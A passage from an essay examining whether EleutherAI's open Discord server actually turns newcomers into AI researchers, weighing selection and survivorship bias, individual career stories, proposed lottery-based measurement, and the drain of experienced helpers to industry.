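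A filter like this can produce impressive results even if the community teaches nothing. Suppose 1,000 people join a project, and 100 of them are well prepared and have plenty of free time. Of those 100, 40% will become researchers with or without the server, compared with 2% of the other 900. A year later, 60 of the well-prepared people and 45 of the others are still there.

About 25 of the 105 who stayed become researchers (24%), compared with about 33 of the 895 who left (4%). Those who stayed are about six times as likely to become researchers, even though the server made no difference to anyone in this example. Looking only at the 25 would be misleading, because many of them would have moving stories and be sincerely grateful to the server.

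Survivorship bias makes this worse. The 33 who left and became researchers anyway would be useful for comparison, but EleutherAI has no particular reason to interview them. The hundreds who left and did something else are even harder to find. The participant in several Discord research groups who listed the ways newcomers drop out wrote that these groups are too new for proper statistics and that even identifying the people who tried this route and failed is hard.

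#### Evidence that it mattered

Still, selection alone doesn't easily explain some of the individual stories. Purohit had no stable job before joining and credits particular friendships for the job that followed. Although a talented engineer would probably have found work eventually, finding it a year or two earlier is a real effect, and people can report that kind of effect on themselves fairly reliably.

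Khan's case is stronger because Khan had another career option. Khan spent the summer of 2023 at Goldman Sachs and was offered a full-time job there. In the interview with EleutherAI that year, Khan was still looking forward to either graduate school or a return to work as a software developer. Khan then went to the Max Planck Institute for an internship, after giving a talk there about the work done with EleutherAI. A single career can hardly provide stronger evidence, but Khan might have got the internship because of other research, and may have arranged it before giving the talk.

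Other careers have too many plausible causes to separate. Hoagy Cunningham, who later worked at Anthropic, had started the sparse autoencoder project before bringing it to EleutherAI's server, and was also in MATS at the time. One could reasonably credit MATS, the server or his own initiative.

EleutherAI probably made a real difference to a fairly small number of people who were already able and persistent but lacked computing power, collaborators or anyone to vouch for them. There is much less reason to think that joining turns an average newcomer into a researcher.

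#### Good timing

The people in these stories also joined at an unusually good time. In 2020 many machine learning researchers had little interest in GPT-3. A hobbyist with donated processors could work close to the frontier, and those who did gained rare experience just as companies began to want it.

Many other groups have since trained and published large models, so having helped with one makes a contributor stand out less now. There are also more employers, so it is hard to say whether a newcomer's chances are better or worse than before. Because of these changes, the careers of people who joined in 2020 are a poor guide to a newcomer's chances today.

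#### What would settle it

Surveys of how people entered AI safety reach only people already in the field. If they include questions about online communities, they can estimate what share of researchers once belonged to a community's server. They can't by themselves show what share of people on a server become researchers, which is the figure a newcomer wants. If 100 out of 500 safety researchers had once been active on such a server, the route would look important, but if 20,000 people had tried it, the chance of success would be only 0.5%.

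A community could get a better figure by choosing a month, listing everyone who first posted then, including those who later gave up, and looking up what they were doing three years later. This would replace the guesses in the table above, though it wouldn't separate the effect of the server from the effect of being the sort of person who posts.

Measuring the effect itself would require leaving part of the selection to chance. EleutherAI's summer programme could choose the participants it is sure about as usual, then draw lots for the remaining places among applicants it considers about equally good. If 40% of those who won the draw were in research jobs two years later, compared with 20% of those who lost, the comparison would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2026 programme had room for at most 71 people, so this would take several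 summers. It would also measure only the effect of the mentored programme, because the open server already admits everyone and so cannot assign places by lottery.

### When the best helpers leave

A community loses members when it helps them find jobs. EleutherAI acknowledged in 2023 that many of its core members had taken jobs elsewhere or started companies. They knew why old decisions had been made and could quickly tell newcomers when an idea had already failed.

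The size of the problem depends on how long people stay. In a community that is neither growing nor shrinking,

experienced helpers = new helpers per year × average years each one stays.

If ten members a year become good enough to advise others, and they stay for two years on average, the server has about 20 advisers at any time. If employers start hiring them after one year, the number falls to 10, even though the server trains newcomers as well as before. To get back to 20, it would have to train twice as many people a year with half as many advisers.

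One participant in several Discord research groups believes that many of the researchers active before about 2022 have left for companies and start-ups, and that those who replaced them aren't as good. The participant suggests that AI has become so mainstream that even a middling researcher can now get a well-paid job, so fewer strong researchers have time for a Discord server. The participant also thinks that very active beginners can lower the quality of discussion until the remaining experts move elsewhere.

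This is one observer's impression, and it is easy to compare members who left after years of practice with members who have just joined. Most of EleutherAI's early members were also new to the field when they started, so a fair comparison would be between newcomers in 2020 and newcomers in 2026, and today's might do quite well. The explanation about jobs still makes sense, and the departures would hurt newcomers even if the new members were just as talented, because a talented person in their first month can't yet give the advice of someone in their third year. The observer doesn't consider the departures a failure and says these groups have always been a stepping stone.

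People who take a job don't necessarily leave the community. Leahy promised to stay available for chat and advice, and initially sat on the new institute's board. According to ivy.fm's *Podcasts about eleutherai*, Quentin Anthony was head of model training at the AI company Zyphra in August 2025 while still contributing to EleutherAI. The institute's staff page now lists Anthony as its head of high-performance computing. A newcomer with a question about training across many processors may get more help from an expert who spends most of the week at a company than from a full-time volunteer who has never done it.

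Contributors who join AI companies, however, usually can't discuss unpublished work and have to be careful even with opinions. Gao has continued to post thoughts about interpretability in public since joining OpenAI, at least once with a note that they were personal and not necessarily the team's. Employees can still give general advice fairly freely, but they mostly can't share the failed experiments and half-supported guesses that made the server worth reading, because employers want to keep those private.

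The most direct way to keep contributors is to pay them, as EleutherAI's institute does for a few. A community without that kind of money could ask less of former members. Someone with a demanding job may refuse to supervise a project for six months but agree to spend an hour with a reading group, or to answer one hard question that other members have already narrowed down. It helps to ask soon after they leave, while they still recognise the names in the channel.
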